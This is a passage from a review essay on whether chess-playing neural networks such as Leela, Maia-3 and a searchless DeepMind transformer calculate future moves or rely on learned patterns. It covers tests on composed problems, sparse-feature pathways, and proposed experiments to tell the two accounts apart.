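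For test positions, p.b. used chess problems that people had composed rather than taken from games. Composers want solutions that are hard to guess, and their positions often look unlike anything that arises in play, so a network without a general method should struggle with them. p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. Many use invented rules. p.b. removed these and checked the other solutions with the engine Stockfish, which left 54,424 problems under normal rules, all with White to move and win.

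Most of these still didn't suit the test. In many composed mates, White is winning easily and the difficulty is finding the fastest win, which Leela was never trained to do. So p.b. kept the 1,895 problems in which only one first move wins. Of these, 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves, counting only White's moves.

Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. By contrast, it solved 88.6% of ordinary Lichess puzzles in a test by Sandmann and colleagues, where it had to find every move of the solution. The table compares p.b.'s more detailed results with what p.b. would expect from a player who calculates.

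| Measure | Expected from calculation | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mates solved | Lower for longer mates | Mostly higher for longer mates |
| Chance of winning, solved mates | High, and lower for longer mates | About 40%, whatever the length |
| Chance of winning, missed mates | Much lower than for solved mates | About 30% |
| Chance of winning, solved problems with White far behind in material | Still high | Close to zero |

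The "chance of winning" is the value head's estimate before White has moved. p.b. expected it to jump when Leela found a win, as a person's confidence does, but saw no jump. p.b. thinks Leela recognises several tactical motifs that might combine into something good and favours a move that fits them, without working out whether the combination wins.

### How much the results rule out

The result for longer mates is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may have an explanation unrelated to how Leela works. p.b. suggests that the composer of a short mate has few moves in which to be original, so the first move tends to be more surprising. If so, the short problems have harder first moves, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

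If Leela looks ahead in the way reported, its performance should also change little over most of this range. A mate in n takes 2n − 1 moves, counting both sides' moves. Cruz's limit of seven moves corresponds to a mate in four, while p.b.'s problems run up to mate in nine, or 17 moves. From mate in five onward, a network with this limit could not reach the end of the line, so its success would depend on how natural the first move looks. Only the mates in two, three and four can test whether Leela does worse as the line gets longer.

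The figures of 40% and 30% allow a rough estimate of how often Leela might have found the mate. Suppose that it gives White a 95% chance whenever it has found one, and a 30% chance in all other problems, solved or not. If f is the share of solved mates that it has really found, the average for solved mates is

0.95 f + 0.30 (1 − f) = 0.40

which gives f ≈ 0.15. On these assumptions, Leela found the mate in about one in seven of the problems it "solved" and got the first move right in the others for some other reason. If finding a mate raised its estimate only to 60%, the share would be one in three. p.b. accepted that the results fit a mixture of this kind, in which patterns do most of the work and look-ahead occasionally contributes.

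A correct first move also doesn't necessarily mean that Leela evaluates the move as winning. In each of these problems, every other move fails to win, and some may lose quickly. Leela could choose the correct move as the best chance in a position it evaluates as bad, which would explain a correct choice alongside a low estimate.

The material result is the hardest to reconcile with calculation. A forced mate wins however many pieces White has lost, so a player who had seen it would ignore the material count. But in the problems Leela solves, its average estimate of White's winning chances drops almost to zero when White is far enough behind. This does not rule out a smaller contribution from look-ahead, because changes near zero are hard to see on a graph of probabilities. If the missing material sets the log odds of winning at −8 and information about the mate adds 3, the probability rises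 from 0.03% to 0.7%, and both would look like zero. Reporting log odds would show such a contribution. Even then, a network that adds a little evidence for a mate and still rates the position as lost has not calculated the line in the way a human player would.

Other measurements of the value head fit the look-ahead account better. On the Lichess puzzles, corrupting the third-move target lowers the value head's estimate as well as the probability of the right move. Sandmann and colleagues looked at cases where Leela finds the solution at an intermediate layer but plays something else, and found that the value head still rates the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of them. But that comparison starts with the move already on the board, so the network has one less step to calculate than in the test p.b. wanted.

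### Luck and the choice of puzzles

Jenner replied that the composed problems are probably so hard that Leela often can't work them out, and that it may find many of the first moves partly by luck. By luck he meant that the right move can look natural for reasons unrelated to why it wins. The value head's uncertainty would then be appropriate, and the test would provide little evidence about positions that Leela can work out.

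He and his colleagues had used Little Demon 2 to filter out such cases, so Leela's success on the remaining puzzles was better evidence that it had noticed the hidden tactic. Jenner made four predictions about p.b.'s problems:

- The patching and ablation effects would be smaller than in the Lichess puzzles.
- Little Demon 2 would give the right first move a noticeable probability, whereas in the Lichess puzzles it gave less than 5%.
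- Leela would be much less confident in its choice.
- Leela would often get later moves wrong even after finding the first one.

He offered to check them if p.b. shared the problems. He also pointed out that the third was very likely to be correct, since he and his colleagues had kept only puzzles in which Leela's confidence was at least 50%. Neither of them reported such a check in the exchange.

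p.b. had considered filtering the problems with a weaker network but decided against it. Critics could have said that p.b. had picked out the problems that such networks are bad at, and then shown that a bigger network is bad at them too. This is a fair worry about the success rate. It matters less for the comparison of the two heads, which could use only problems that Leela solves and Little Demon 2 fails. The question there would be how confident Leela is when it succeeds, and the filter would not directly fix the answer.

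However, the filter used by Jenner and colleagues doesn't answer p.b.'s main objection. Leela is much larger than Little Demon 2 and could store far more patterns, with many more exceptions to each. Excluding every puzzle that the smaller network solves removes the easy patterns and many lucky guesses, but not the puzzles that a larger stock of patterns could solve.

Jenner's account of the project also shows how much the results depend on which puzzles were selected. In the post, he recalls that early experiments on unfiltered tactics puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, probably because pattern matching was enough to solve many of them. The results became clearer once the researchers dropped the puzzles that the weaker network could solve. In the comments, he adds informally that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes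 from good decisions in ordinary positions, which add up over a game.

The two sides therefore ended up fairly close on how much look-ahead contributes. p.b. thought the results ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's skill at solving puzzles or predicting who will win. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but he did not think that such unusual problems could rule out a larger contribution. p.b. granted that they did not disagree much, because Jenner had claimed only that Leela looks ahead, while p.b. was arguing against search and anything that deserves to be called reasoning. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, although the paper doesn't claim this.

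### A turning point or a spectrum

The remaining disagreement was about whether patterns and calculation are different in kind. Jenner thinks they lie on a continuous spectrum. A network that knows the knight sacrifice on these exact squares might also apply it to the mirror image, with the king on a8. Or it might learn that the pawn on h7 doesn't really defend g6, because capturing there would open the h-file, and use this for captures on g6 by other pieces too.

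Exceptions can generalise in the same way. Suppose that a network has seen a bishop block a rook's mate from h4. Jenner listed further cases that it might then get right without having seen them:

1. The rook gives mate from h3 instead.
2. The rook gives mate from any square on the h-file.
3. The rook gives mate anywhere on the board.
4. A bishop gives the mate.
5. The rook traps a queen instead of mating a king.

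He does not think patterns end and look-ahead begins at any particular point in such a list. He places Leela somewhere in the middle, with no fully general procedure but with mechanisms for considering future moves that it uses across many kinds of position. His main evidence that these mechanisms are shared comes from the attention heads, and he considers the probe evidence more debatable.

p.b. considers every item on the list pattern recognition, however broad the pattern. Looking ahead, in p.b.'s view, means going to the later position and seeing what is there, which can make a player nearly certain of a mate unlike any they have met before. In a fast game, p.b. would check that the conditions for the knight sacrifice hold and play it instantly, without calculating. Calculation is a separate, effortful activity in which a player plays out the moves in the mind and may discover something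 that experience of similar positions would not have suggested.

p.b. also made an argument about storage. A network that relies on patterns gets better by storing more of them, while a search procedure needs less stored knowledge. If training pushed a network from one toward the other, there should be a turning point at which it starts to discard stored knowledge in favour of a general algorithm. Researchers have observed such a change, known as grokking, in small networks on toy tasks: the network first memorises its training examples and much later learns the rule behind them. p.b. thinks that this does not happen in Leela.

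Jenner conceded that if there is such a turning point, Leela is probably below it, because he expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. But he finds it more natural to think of a spectrum from a look-up table, which lists a move for every position, to a brute-force search with no chess knowledge. A network starts saving storage as soon as it moves away from the table, so no later point is special. He thinks Leela is far from both ends. Nobody in the debate argues that Leela works like a look-up table, and *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a study of networks that play chess without search, calls memorisation in chess "futile".

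The full Lc0 engine is a problem for the storage argument because it searches and also relies on a network with roughly a hundred million parameters to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Search and a large store of knowledge can work together, so finding many patterns in Leela would not show that it lacks look-ahead.

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Jenner told Filan that he and his colleagues would have liked to find a clear search tree but settled for a much broader definition of look-ahead, mainly because it described what they could show. By that definition, an elaborate pattern can count as look-ahead if the network represents the rook's later move while checking the pattern, though p.b. would still call it a pattern. Cruz's paper presents the reuse of L12H12 at different depths as look-ahead and also attributes it to "general pattern-matching mechanisms across time".

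But it is an empirical question whether Leela would detect the bishop's block if no such block had occurred in its training, and the answer would matter whatever we called the mechanism.

### Experiments that could separate the accounts

p.b. proposed a thought experiment that turns this question into a test. Someone trains a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. One kind of combination is missing from the training data for the second task but present in the data for the first. The network can then play the combination, but its training never labelled such positions as mates. A network that follows its own predicted moves and evaluates the final position should predict the mate anyway. A network that relies on patterns should miss it, and p.b. expected a success rate of zero or not much more.

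Jenner expected the network to succeed if the missing combination was very narrow. He was less sure about a broad family such as all back-rank mates, in which a rook or queen mates a king trapped on the edge of the board. He also thought success more likely if choosing the move and predicting the mate shared most of the network. But that sharing would make success weaker evidence of look-ahead, because features learned for choosing the move could help to predict the mate without stepping through moves. Removing broader and broader families and measuring how quickly the success rate falls would be more informative.

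A stricter test would withhold the combination from both tasks. Researchers could train one network on all the data and another without any position where a defender can block the final check, then compare them on those positions. Returning the missing examples a few at a time would also test p.b.'s claim about data. A network that calculates should need few or none of them, while one that relies on patterns should improve gradually as it sees more versions of the pattern. p.b. acknowledged that a clear proof that Leela doesn't calculate would require either this kind of control over training or much better tools for reading a network's internals. Small networks would take less compute to train, but they might fail to develop look-ahead that a larger one has.

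Leela itself could be retrained on help-mates, another of p.b.'s suggestions. In a help-mate, Black cooperates with White to get the Black king mated. The two kinds of problem differ in what the solver has to establish about Black's replies. With White to move, they compare as follows:

- **Ordinary mate in two:** White has a first move such that, after every reply, some White move gives mate.
- **Help-mate of the same length:** White has a first move such that, after at least one reply, some White move gives mate.

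A search program needs only a small change to solve help-mates, because it can step through the same moves and pick the worst replies for Black instead of the best. Patterns that record how Black usually defends would help little. p.b. therefore expected a network with a real look-ahead algorithm to learn the new task much faster than one with only patterns, but admitted that the result would be hard to interpret.

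Jenner replied that he expected Leela to learn help-mates faster than an untrained network, but mostly because of knowledge closer to patterns than to search. Leela has already learned how pieces move and what a mated king looks like, which helps with help-mates. A fair comparison would need a second network that has learned the same things but doesn't look ahead, and nobody knows how to build one. Researchers could instead switch off head L12H12 during retraining and test whether Leela learns help-mates more slowly than when they switch off a head that matters equally for ordinary moves.

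Simpler experiments could use the existing network and puzzles. Researchers could repeat p.b.'s comparison of the two heads on the 22,500 Lichess puzzles, where Jenner and colleagues believe that Leela has found the tactic. If the value head's estimates were as uncertain there as on the composed problems, it would be hard to argue that Leela computes where the line leads. Researchers could also apply patching to the composed problems and check whether the third-move target matters most where Leela's estimated chance of winning is highest. This would help identify problems that Leela solves by luck, although a detailed pattern could produce the same correlation.

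Later work has mostly not resolved the objection. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles where Leela favours the right move at an intermediate layer but plays another. They asked whether shallow heuristics or chance could explain why the right move comes out on top there, and answered partly by repeating the patching, ablation and probing experiments on those puzzles. The repeats make chance an unlikely explanation, but p.b.'s argument applies to them as much as to the original experiments. Cruz did not carry out the proposed tests on unfamiliar positions and modified rules.

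Researchers have run tests of this kind on other networks. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports that a chess transformer kept to the rules in very unfamiliar positions but adapted its strategy only partly. As with p.b.'s composed problems, the unfamiliar positions in such tests also tend to be tactically harder. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) acknowledges that it could not fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. A test could address this by keeping the winning line fixed and changing only the pieces around it. For example, the knight sacrifice on g6 could appear once in a normal position and once among oddly placed pieces that don't affect the combination. If Leela calculates the line, it should find the move about equally often in both.

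## Tracing learned features in a newer Leela network

The experiments on T82 identified squares and attention heads that its choice of move depends on, but not what information they hold. Lin and colleagues tried to read this kind of information from BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, by splitting its computation into thousands of small parts that a chess player can inspect and an experimenter can switch off. BT4 has 15 layers, like T82, but Lc0 lists it with 191 million parameters, 32 attention heads per layer and a vector of 1,024 numbers for each square.

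In a sample from Lichess, BT4 without search solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% of mates in three, 77.6% of mates in four and 70.7% of mates in five. p.b. expected such a decline from a player who calculates, but did not find it in T82's results on composed problems. However, Lin and colleagues don't say whether BT4 had to find the whole line or only the first move. If it had to find the whole line, longer mates gave it more chances to go wrong.

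### From vectors to sparse features

A single number in a square's vector usually has no clear meaning. Researchers think that networks represent far more facts than they have numbers by giving each fact its own direction, a particular combination of all the numbers. The directions overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few of the facts apply at once. A sparse feature is an estimate of one such direction, and it is active on only a small share of squares. A training procedure finds the features, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what to look for. For instance, one feature in BT4 is active exactly on the squares that hold an enemy knight.

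Each layer has an attention module, made up of its heads, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each square's vector separately. To find features in the MLPs, Lin and colleagues used transcoders. A transcoder stands in for one MLP. It learns to produce the same output from the same input, but it has to do so through a small number of features:

z = Top-30(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

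Here x is the MLP's input for one square, and z holds the activations of 16,384 features. The Top-30 operation keeps the 30 largest and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_D is the vector that one feature adds to the output ŷ.

Attention modules need a different substitute, because one head may do several unrelated jobs and several heads may share one job. For this problem He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, developed low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It replaces the heads of a layer with thousands of much smaller ones, only a few of which are active at each position. A small head still has attention weights aᵢⱼ, but it moves only one number between squares, while an ordinary head in BT4 moves 32. Its activation on square i is

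zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

where w reads a single quantity from the vector of each square. Each term of the sum is the contribution of one square, so researchers can see where the information came from as well as where it arrived.

He and colleagues first tried this on language models. When Llama-3.1-8B receives "36+62=", three of the small heads move information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to work that the model spreads over several ordinary heads. Something similar could explain why L12H12 in T82 seems to do different things in different types of puzzle.

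Lin and colleagues trained both substitutes for every layer of BT4 on positions from Lichess games. The substitutes approximate each module's output, reproducing more than 60% of its variance. They do worst on attention in the middle layers, so the features may miss some of the information passed between squares there.

The researchers named features by looking at the positions where they were most active, and checked some of the names with simple rules. Features for piece types and piece movements matched their rules closely, while those for tactics matched less well. They describe one feature in layer 13 as marking squares where the player's queen or rook can give checkmate. The rule for it tests only the weaker condition that such a piece could give check there, and only 64.5% of the feature's activations satisfied it.

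*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) describes an earlier search for sparse features in Leela that aimed more directly at planning. Poupart ran an older convolutional network on a position and on a later position from either a good or an inferior continuation. A sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations from a few features, then learned to separate what the two continuations had in common from what distinguished them. A probe on its features could barely tell good continuations from inferior ones. Its F1 score was 0.58, and guessing between two equally common classes would give 0.5. Poupart picked the illustrated features by hand and did not intervene on them. The network also received the later position as input, so the method could not show that the network had anticipated that position from the earlier one.

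Monroe and colleagues trained a related kind of transcoder on Maia-3 in what they call a preliminary investigation, and found features on the squares involved in forks and pins. Neither study traced how features combine to produce a particular move.

### Building a pathway for one move

To connect features with a move, Lin and colleagues change them one at a time inside BT4. If a is a feature's activation on some square and W is the vector that the feature adds, they replace the residual-stream vector h with

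h + α · a · W

With α = −1 this cancels the feature's contribution, and the rest of BT4 then runs as usual. For a chosen move, they proceed as follows:

1. Record the active features on every square, up to 57,600 in all (30 features × 64 squares × 30 modules).
2. Cancel each one in turn, measure how the probability of the move changes, and keep the most influential (200 in the main case).
3. For each pair of these features, cancel the earlier one and measure how the activation of the later one changes. Link the two if it changes by more than 10%.

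The paper calls the resulting network of linked features a reasoning pathway. The interventions take place in BT4 itself, so the measured effects on its output are real even though the substitutes are imperfect. The feature names, however, are still interpretations.

### A mate in one at 28.8%

In the main case, White can checkmate in one move by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, protected by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 that also gives check and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. Such failures are rare, since BT4 scores 99.6% on mates in one.

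Several features in the pathway for the mate do what a chess player would expect. Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, move information about the bishop from square d3 to square h7. Blocking this transfer in all three lowered the mate's probability to 23.4%. Another feature marks squares that Black's rook on f7 guards along its row. It is active on g7, where a Black knight stands, but not on h7 behind the knight. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook guarded the pawn there, the probability fell to 9.3%.

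Cancelling the feature that registers a White pawn on g2 had a much larger effect, raising the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 90.6%, even though the pawn has no part in the mate. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defensive considerations, which they call "defensive fixation". Sandmann and colleagues report a similar preference for safe moves in the late layers of T82.

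The follow-up tests explain only a little of the jump. Suppressing a feature related to exchanging queens on h3, the queen's square, raised the mate's probability by 3.6 percentage points. Copying a feature for threats from Black's rook or queen, found on g2, to g7 lowered the pawn capture's probability from 35.8% to 32.6%.

The pawn may also be less irrelevant than it seems. It guards White's queen on h3 and stands in front of White's king, so the two other moves may really be worse without it. BT4's raw scores fit this explanation at least in part:

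| Move | Score originally | Score without the pawn feature |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 2.04 | 3.53 |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 2.26 | −0.79 |
| Queen takes d7 | 1.95 | −2.24 |

The mate's score rose by 1.49, which would have raised its probability to about 64% if the other scores had stayed the same. The rest of the increase came from lower scores for the two competing moves. Lin and colleagues don't report how an engine evaluates those moves. If both also win easily, preferring one of them to the mate was a minor error at most.

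Whichever explanation is right, a mate in one is weak evidence about whether BT4 represents future moves. The game ends with the move BT4 is choosing, so there is no later move to represent. Finding the mate requires only information about which squares the pieces control and where the king can go.

### The knight sacrifice in BT4

An appendix case bears more directly on look-ahead. It contains the same combination as the knight puzzle, and BT4 chooses the sacrifice on g6. In the pathway for this move, Lin and colleagues found features on g6 for the h7 pawn's control of that square and a group of features on h4 for an attack by the rook. They take the h4 group to represent the later mating move. Attention features then carry this information from h4 to g6. They name one of these, number 1078, in layer 14, the last layer before the policy head.

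BT4 seems to represent the later rook move on that move's target square, and the information flows to the target square of the first move, as Jenner and colleagues found in T82. This agreement is useful because BT4 is a different network and Lin and colleagues started from features instead of squares. But it rests on one position, and the researchers knew its solution when they named the features.

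There is also less causal evidence here than for the mate in one. The only supporting interventions are those used to build every pathway, in which the researchers cancel features and keep the ones with the most influence. Lin and colleagues report no separate test of the connection from h4 to g6, no figure for how much the sacrifice's probability depends on it, and no comparison with other squares, whereas Jenner and colleagues had all three kinds of evidence for T82.

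What the features on h4 represent matters most for the objection that Leela only recognises multi-move patterns. In the mate-in-one case, the feature for threats from Black's rook or queen marks squares where one of these pieces could give check within two moves, with at most two pieces in the way. A network could work this out from the current board by checking distances and counting blockers, even though it describes a possible future check. The rook features on h4 could work the same way and be active because only one pawn stands between h4 and the king.

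Sparse features make this testable. Researchers could add a Black bishop that can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, and see whether the features on h4 switch off. If they stayed on, they would probably mark only a possible attack along the file. If they switched off for many kinds of defence, including rare ones, they would be harder to explain as a stored pattern.

Two other appendix cases involve later moves, which again were not tested separately. In one, the opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and BT4 moves a knight to a square where it guards h7. An attention feature in layer 13 marks on h7 that the knight can defend it, and one in layer 14 carries this information to the knight's target square. In the other, BT4 gives 42.7% to a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move that keeps White's advantage. Lin and colleagues interpret its pathway as including a later queen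 check on f7 and Black's reply, a queen move to e7. A representation of Black's reply would be especially interesting because patching in T82 found no clear effect from the opponent's moves, but the evidence for it here depends on how the researchers interpret the pathway.

### How much two pathways overlap

Lin and colleagues also built pathways for BT4's two most probable moves in a large set of positions. They kept the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The last column gives the approximate number of shared features implied by their averages.

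| Positions | Average overlap | Shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (top two moves at least 80 points apart) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Undecided (at most 20 points apart) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |

The two pathways also have little influence on each other. In confident positions, cancelling an earlier feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but later features in the other pathway by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about the candidate moves, which they say is consistent with the design of the policy head.

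### Separate pathways without a comparison

The policy head may explain much of the separation. It reads only a move's source and target squares, so two moves that share neither square depend on entirely different vectors at the end of the network, regardless of what earlier layers computed. In 1,000 random positions, the influential features became more concentrated on a move's two squares from layer to layer, and in layer 14 almost all of the influence was on those squares. The larger overlap between moves from the same square is also consistent with this explanation.

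The counting method probably also lowers the measured overlap between pathways. Lin and colleagues give 0.17% as the overlap expected by chance, which is 100 divided by 57,600, so they seem to count the same feature on two squares as two features. If BT4 applied the same calculation to g6 and to f7, the pathways would look separate.

Measuring influence by probability also understates features that raise the scores of both moves. Suppose the two moves have 45% each and all other moves together have 10%. Cancelling a feature that adds 1 to the first move's score alone lowers that move's probability to 23%. Cancelling a feature that adds 1 to both scores lowers each move's probability only to 38%, because both scores fall together and the other moves have little probability to begin with. The shared feature is therefore less likely to be among the top 100, even though it raises the first move's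 score by the same amount.

The figure of 1.63% needs particular care because it may partly reflect noise. Lin and colleagues mostly study moves with a probability above 25%, because the effects on less likely moves are noisier. When the top two moves are at least 80 percentage points apart, the second has a probability of at most 10%, and noise in its pathway would reduce the overlap.

Separate pathways would look much the same whether the network computes where each line leads and leaves the comparison to the final softmax, or detects a promising pattern for each move without computing any replies. Cruz's experiment, which corrupted one of two lines in T82, does not settle this question either.

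Measuring effects on the raw scores, and only in layers well before the policy head, would remove some of these difficulties. Maia-3 would be another useful control, because it has the same kind of policy head but learned to predict the moves of human players at all levels. If its pathways overlapped as little as BT4's, we could infer little from the separation about whether BT4 compares lines.

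## Other transformers that play chess without search

Most of the causal evidence for look-ahead comes from a single network, T82. Several other transformers choose chess moves without search, but their inputs differ from T82's and they learned to predict different things. Researchers have mostly tested how well these networks play and have rarely intervened on their activations to look for future moves.

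### A network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a 16-layer transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate the engine Stockfish 16. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move.

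The network receives a position, written as 77 characters, and one candidate move. It returns a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. To choose a move, an outside program runs the network once for every legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest expected value. The outside program therefore compares the moves, whereas Leela's policy head scores them all in one pass.

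On Lichess the network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people, but only 2299 against bots. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. T82's policy head solved 88.6% in the same test and its value head 95.9%. The value head is the fairer comparison, because it too evaluates one move at a time. (The paper lists T82 as a convolutional network, although it is a transformer.)

Ruoss and colleagues describe three weaknesses:

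- **Repetition.** A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The input contains no record of earlier positions, so the network can't see such a draw coming.
- **Indecision when winning.** The training data gave every forced mate a value of 100%, so a mate in three looked no better than a mate in five. The network sometimes wandered between winning plans. On Lichess, the researchers let Stockfish pick the move when the network rated its top five moves above 99%.
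- **Tactical mistakes.** A chess master who looked through some games found occasional slips, which bots may punish more severely than people do.

The first two come from the input and the training labels, so they reveal little about look-ahead. The third could occur with or without look-ahead.

The network's strength doesn't show whether it looks ahead either. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorised positions can't explain its results, but it may have learned patterns that span several moves. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. But their tests compare its outputs with Stockfish's, and two different calculations can produce similar outputs.

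One of their experiments tested whether a network might carry out successive steps of a search in successive layers. They varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping its size at 9 million parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5% with 8 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. A network that used each extra layer to look further ahead should have kept improving. However, the deeper networks also had narrower layers, which may have cancelled out a benefit. Recognising a complicated pattern without looking ahead might also need several layers.

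### Positions unlike the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár tested a similar network on strange positions in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025). They used the same training positions and network size, but trained the network to output a move in one pass, as Leela's policy head does, with Stockfish's best move as the target. Before training, they removed all positions with extra pieces from pawn promotion, such as a third white queen, and all positions where one side had two bishops on the same colour of square.

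| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Solves whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | – |
| Many white knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game. The network's low rate of agreement with Stockfish there is only partly a sign of weak play, because a starting position offers many good moves, and 88.8% of the network's choices were among Stockfish's top ten.

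The puzzle results are more informative. Accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points on a kind of board that never occurred in training, so what the network learned is fairly general. But a third queen may stand far from the winning combination, in which case a pattern that ignores irrelevant squares would still work.

In full games against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network rated 214 points above Stockfish's level 1 in ordinary chess and 24 points below it in Chess960. On Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. The researchers suggest this is because people also rely on familiar openings and patterns, so they get weaker in Chess960 too, while Stockfish searches as usual. The drop against Stockfish points to a large role for learned patterns, but it doesn't exclude look-ahead. A player who calculates a few moves ahead still has to judge the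 resulting position, which is harder when the position is unfamiliar.

The network did worst at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White still has to give checkmate, but Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces, and the input doesn't indicate this new goal. Against weakened versions of an engine for chess variants, the network won 76 of 250 games as Black but only 31 of 250 as White, whose goal is unchanged, so the new goal can't be the main reason for its losses. But a board with 36 pawns is so unlike the training positions that a network might misjudge it whether it relies on patterns or calculates a few moves ahead.

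Small edits to ordinary positions avoid some of these problems. Razlighi and colleagues removed a piece or moved it to a neighbouring square, without changing the squares involved in the original solution, and used Stockfish to check whether the best move had changed. Their image-editing model kept its move on 82.3% of the boards where that move was still best, but on only 35.3% of the boards where it wasn't. Copying the move from the most similar training position gave 36.2% and 32.1%. The model therefore responds to tactically important details, but so would a model that had learned a pattern with many exceptions.

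They also grouped the puzzles by difficulty. Their video model, which draws a whole line of play, found the first move of 92.4% of mates in one, 87.2% of mates in two, 76.7% of mates in three and 64.4% of longer mates. These figures count only the first move, so the decline can't be due to longer solutions having more moves to get wrong. This is the decline p.b. expected from a player who calculates.

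The results differed when the researchers grouped the puzzles by how deep Stockfish had to search to find each solution. The video model's accuracy was 47.5% at depths of 2 to 3 and 44.8% at depths of 10 to 30, with little change in between. A model that worked through only a few moves should have lost more accuracy on the deepest puzzles. However, Stockfish's depth is a rough measure of how many moves a player must foresee, because even its shallowest search follows captures and uses an evaluation network trained on deeper searches.

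Another of their experiments suggests that the training target matters. In a maze with two identical corridors, a wall partway down one determined the correct first step. A model trained only on first steps ignored walls more than two cells away. With the same amount of training, a model that learned to draw the whole route took account of walls up to twelve cells away. Leela's policy head also learns only the current move. It had far more training, so the two-cell limit doesn't apply to it, but a network that learned to predict whole lines of play might look further ahead.

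### A network with an adjustable skill level

Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves, takes a player's rating as an input, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or an expert. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines which layers matter more as the rating rises, using a version with 23 million parameters and 8 layers of 16 heads.

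Litman switched off each of the 128 heads in turn and measured how much the raw score of a chosen move changed. If M(l) is the total size of the changes for layer l, the average depth of the heads that matter is

C = Σ l · M(l) / Σ M(l)

Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 increased C by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by other pieces. C also increased for quiet moves and blunders. For ordinary puzzles, Litman therefore subtracted the shift in C for the network's best other move in the same position. The table shows the remaining shift for some puzzle types, with 350 puzzles in each.

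| Puzzle type | Extra shift in layers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mate in one | +0.154 | 0.112 to 0.196 |
| Mate in two | +0.098 | 0.053 to 0.143 |
| Mate in three | +0.115 | 0.062 to 0.164 |
| Sacrifice | +0.012 | −0.037 to 0.063 |

If a higher rating made Maia-3 look further ahead, and deeper layers handled the later moves, mates in three should have shifted more than mates in one. The measured difference is −0.039 layers, with a margin of about ±0.066 if the two sets of puzzles are treated as independent, so any extra shift for mates in three is at most 0.03 layers. Sacrifices showed no clear extra shift, although patching has its largest effects on them in T82.

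This is only indirect evidence about look-ahead, because a layer's depth in the network does not correspond to a number of moves ahead. For example, in T82, the single head L12H12 carries information about both the third and fifth moves. Also, switching off a head measures how much the current move depends on that head, not whether the head carries information about a later move.

The average can also rise without any calculation moving to a deeper layer. Suppose the heads in layer 2 contribute 3 units and those in layer 6 contribute 1, so C is 3. If layer 6's contribution triples, C rises to 4, although layer 2 works as before. Litman found a similar pattern for forks. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two deeper heads contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700. One of these deeper heads attends from valuable pieces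 to squares where a knight could fork them, and a network can identify those squares from the current board.

A higher rating may simply make the network use information it already has. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in the earlier Maia-2. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, and average accuracy stayed near 96% at every rating. In positions where the network blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones, retraining only the output layer raised its accuracy at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%. The activations at low ratings already contained most of the information needed to find the better move. But the concepts describe the current board, so this doesn't show that Maia-2 had calculated a line of future moves.

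A direct test would patch the third-move target in Maia-3 at ratings of 700 and 2500, and compare the effects.

### Networks that read a list of moves

All these networks receive the current position as input. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, instead trained two transformers to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million Lichess games. They never received a board or the rules, so they had to infer the position from the moves.

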